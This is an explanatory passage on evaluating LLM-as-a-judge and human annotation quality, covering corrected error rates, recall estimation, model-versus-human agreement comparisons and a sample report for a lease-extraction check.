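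Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. Two language models judged the answers that two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. For the judge Mistral Large, the catch rate minus the false flag rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Applying one pair of rates to both models' answers could reverse the comparison, with an interval that made the wrong conclusion look certain. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each answering model before deciding whether to use one pair for both. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so when that difference is small, any mistake in measuring them has a large effect.

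When few answers are known, the estimated false flag rate can exceed the observed rate, which makes the corrected rate negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the judge's two rates for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A company that gets a negative rate should report that the data can't support a correction instead of rounding up to zero.

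An observed rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns in AI agents handling transactions, and concludes that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. This is right if some kinds of error never trigger a flag, but if the judge caught 20% of every kind, no flags in 300 items would make an error rate above 5% unlikely.

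*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to report a correction. A judge model decided whether pairs of comments from reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar. To calculate the interval, the researchers resampled whole papers, to account for related comments, and redrew the judge's two rates each time. They acknowledged that the labelled pairs included no comparisons between two human reviewers, so they had to assume the judge's rates were the same for such comparisons.

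### Finding what the model left out

Annotators who verify a list judge only the entries on it, so their verdicts measure the model's precision but not its recall, the share of facts in the source that the model extracted.

Suppose the company also asks the model to list every break clause, a clause that lets the landlord or tenant end a lease early. The model lists 80 clauses from 250 leases, and annotators find that 76 are correct, so precision is 95%. If the leases contain 100 break clauses, recall is 76%. Annotators never see the 24 clauses the model missed, so two people who verify the list perfectly will have a kappa of 1 despite the omissions.

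To estimate recall, someone has to search a random sample of leases without seeing the model's list. If they find 20 clauses in 50 leases and the model listed 15 of those clauses, estimated recall is 75%. The interval is wide, about 53% to 89%, because it depends on the 20 clauses, not the 50 leases. Searchers also miss things, and the annotators in the cohort-name study often disagreed about what to include, so it is better for two people to search and then settle their differences. They should also check the clauses that only the model found, since some may be correct.

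Researchers ordinarily measure recall when they extract the data independently. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared two AI tools with data that two people had extracted, so they could report both precision and recall, which were between 88.8% and 92.2%.

For fixed fields, such as the notice period, the simplest safeguard is to include blank fields among the items. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which covers research into the costs and outcomes of health care, found that 72.9% of AI-assisted extractions were accurate, 13.4% incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing. Leaving out the missing ones would have raised the apparent accuracy to about 79%. Accuracy would have been overstated most for patient characteristics, where missing values (17.9%) were twice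 as common as incorrect ones (8.9%).

Models also make the opposite mistake and fill in a value that the source doesn't contain. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, false information was more common when an article hadn't reported the requested data. The sample should therefore include fields where the right answer is "not stated".

### Is a model as good as a person?

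Researchers often argue that a model is as good as a human annotator because it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. *Auto-Features* and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* both make comparisons of this kind. The argument can fail even when the numbers are correct, especially if the model is compared with adjudicated labels.

Suppose two annotators each choose between two possible labels, are right on 90% of items, and make unrelated mistakes. They agree on 82% of items, because a mistake by either one usually causes a disagreement. Now suppose that adjudication produces perfect labels, and a model matches 82% of them. The two agreement figures are equal, but the model is wrong on 18% of items and each annotator on only 10%. Comparing the model with the annotators' original labels shows the difference, because the model agrees with each annotator on only about 76% of items if its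 mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, made both comparisons. They studied how papers in natural language processing (NLP) describe the people who annotate data. Twelve researchers recorded up to 26 details about each of 72 annotation tasks in 41 papers, such as how many annotators took part and whether they were paid. At least two people annotated each paper separately, discussed their differences and took unresolved ones to a third. Six language models recorded the same details, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did best.

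| Comparison | Percent agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| Gemini with the adjudicated labels | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| Gemini with individual people's labels | 74.8% | 0.602 |

Comparing Gemini with individual people's original labels is fairer to people than comparing it with the adjudicated labels. Discussion had removed many human mistakes from the adjudicated labels, while the figure for agreement between two people includes the mistakes of both. Gemini seems slightly ahead of people when compared with the adjudicated labels. When it is compared with the original labels, its percent agreement is more than four points below that of two people, although its alpha is still slightly higher.

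Each average combines the alphas for separate details, some of which are unreliable. For annotators' country of origin, which papers rarely mention, two people agreed on 88.7% of tasks but had an alpha of −0.05, while Gemini's alpha against the adjudicated labels was 0.65. Leaving out this one detail raises the human average to 0.612 and lowers Gemini's to 0.604, so the human average becomes the higher one. There are also large differences on other details. People were much more consistent about a paper's topic (0.68, against 0.29 for Gemini), while Gemini did better at recording whether researchers had filtered the annotations afterwards (0.60 against 0.19).

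Gemini's detailed results cover only 64 of the 72 tasks, probably because the other eight matched none of the tasks it extracted. If so, the agreement figures leave out the tasks it missed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues have good evidence that Gemini is useful for describing broad patterns in the literature, but not that it is as accurate as a careful person.

In the second study, the model did clearly worse than people. In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract instructions from 50 manuals for network switches, the devices that connect computers in an office. It extracted an outline of the steps, the detailed procedure and the links between the two. GPT-5 then judged the extractions against written guidelines, and so did two of the researchers.

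GPT-5's kappa with the researchers' agreed verdicts was 0.80 for the outlines, 0.76 for the links and 0.72 for the procedures, which Pan and colleagues call substantial agreement. The researchers' kappas with each other were between 0.90 and 0.96. These must come from their verdicts before discussion, because the researchers reached full consensus afterwards. GPT-5's kappas were lower even though comparing it with settled verdicts gave it an advantage.

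Using GPT-5 for both extraction and checking created a risk that it would approve its own misreadings. The researchers found only two real errors that it had missed, and in both it had labelled settings as steps. Most of the other disagreements concerned categories and formatting, or errors that GPT-5 reported but that did not exist, such as missing asterisks that were in fact there. The false alarms mattered because a low score from GPT-5 triggered a rewrite of the extraction instructions. This happened for the links in five manuals, where many of the reported errors were false alarms.

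A fair test compares the model and the people on the same items against the same reference. With three annotators, the company can compare both A's verdicts and the model's with the settled verdicts of B and C, then repeat this with B and C each taking A's place in turn. Even a model that does as well as each person may share some of their mistakes.

### What researchers report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues then used Gemini to collect details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 NLP papers published between 2018 and 2025. The percentages below come from the counts in their tables.

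| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement measure, such as kappa | 34% | 42% | 40% |
| A way of settling disagreements | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| Annotation guidelines that others can use | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Training for annotators | 13% | 21% | 19% |

Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa were about equally common, with 388, 357 and 347 uses. The published table lists 2,659 tasks for which papers gave an actual agreement value, which is impossible because 1,605 tasks had no agreement measure. The true number is unclear, but it can be at most 40% of tasks.

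These figures make reporting look somewhat worse than it was, because they include tasks with a single annotator, to which agreement and adjudication don't apply. But the team found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which probably favoured papers that describe their annotation well. The percentages are also not corrected for Gemini's mistakes. Its labels for how disagreements were settled matched the adjudicated labels for 79.7% of tasks.

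Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less detail than papers that used people to build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want model evaluations to report much more, including who the annotators were, how many judged each item, what training they had and where readers can find the guidelines. When a model does the annotating, they also want papers to state its exact version, its prompt and how researchers validated its answers.

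### A model report

A report on the lease check could fit into ten lines:

| Part | Report |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Model X, version 2, filled in 1,000 fields from 250 leases. The appendix contains the prompt. |
| Annotators | A and B, both trained lease administrators, judged entries correct or wrong with the model's answer in view. The appendix contains their guidelines. |
| Overlap | Both judged 200 random fields, each from a different lease. Each judged 400 other fields alone. |
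| Agreement before adjudication | Both flagged 10 fields, only A flagged 8, only B flagged 7 and neither flagged 175. Agreement was 92.5% and kappa 0.53 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.76). Specific agreement was 57% on "wrong" and 96% on "correct". |
| Adjudication | C settled the 15 disagreements without knowing who had flagged what, and upheld 8 flags. C found no errors in 30 fields that both had approved. |
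| Observed error rate | 8.8% (88 of 1,000), using one first verdict per field, chosen at random where there were two. |
| Known answers | A and B caught 42 of 60 planted errors (70%) and flagged 4 of 200 entries known to be correct (2%). |
| Corrected error rate | 10% (95% interval about 6% to 14%, treating fields as unrelated). |
| Omissions | D searched 50 random leases for break clauses without seeing the model's list. The model had found 15 of D's 20 clauses (75%, interval 53% to 89%). |
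| Exclusions | None. |
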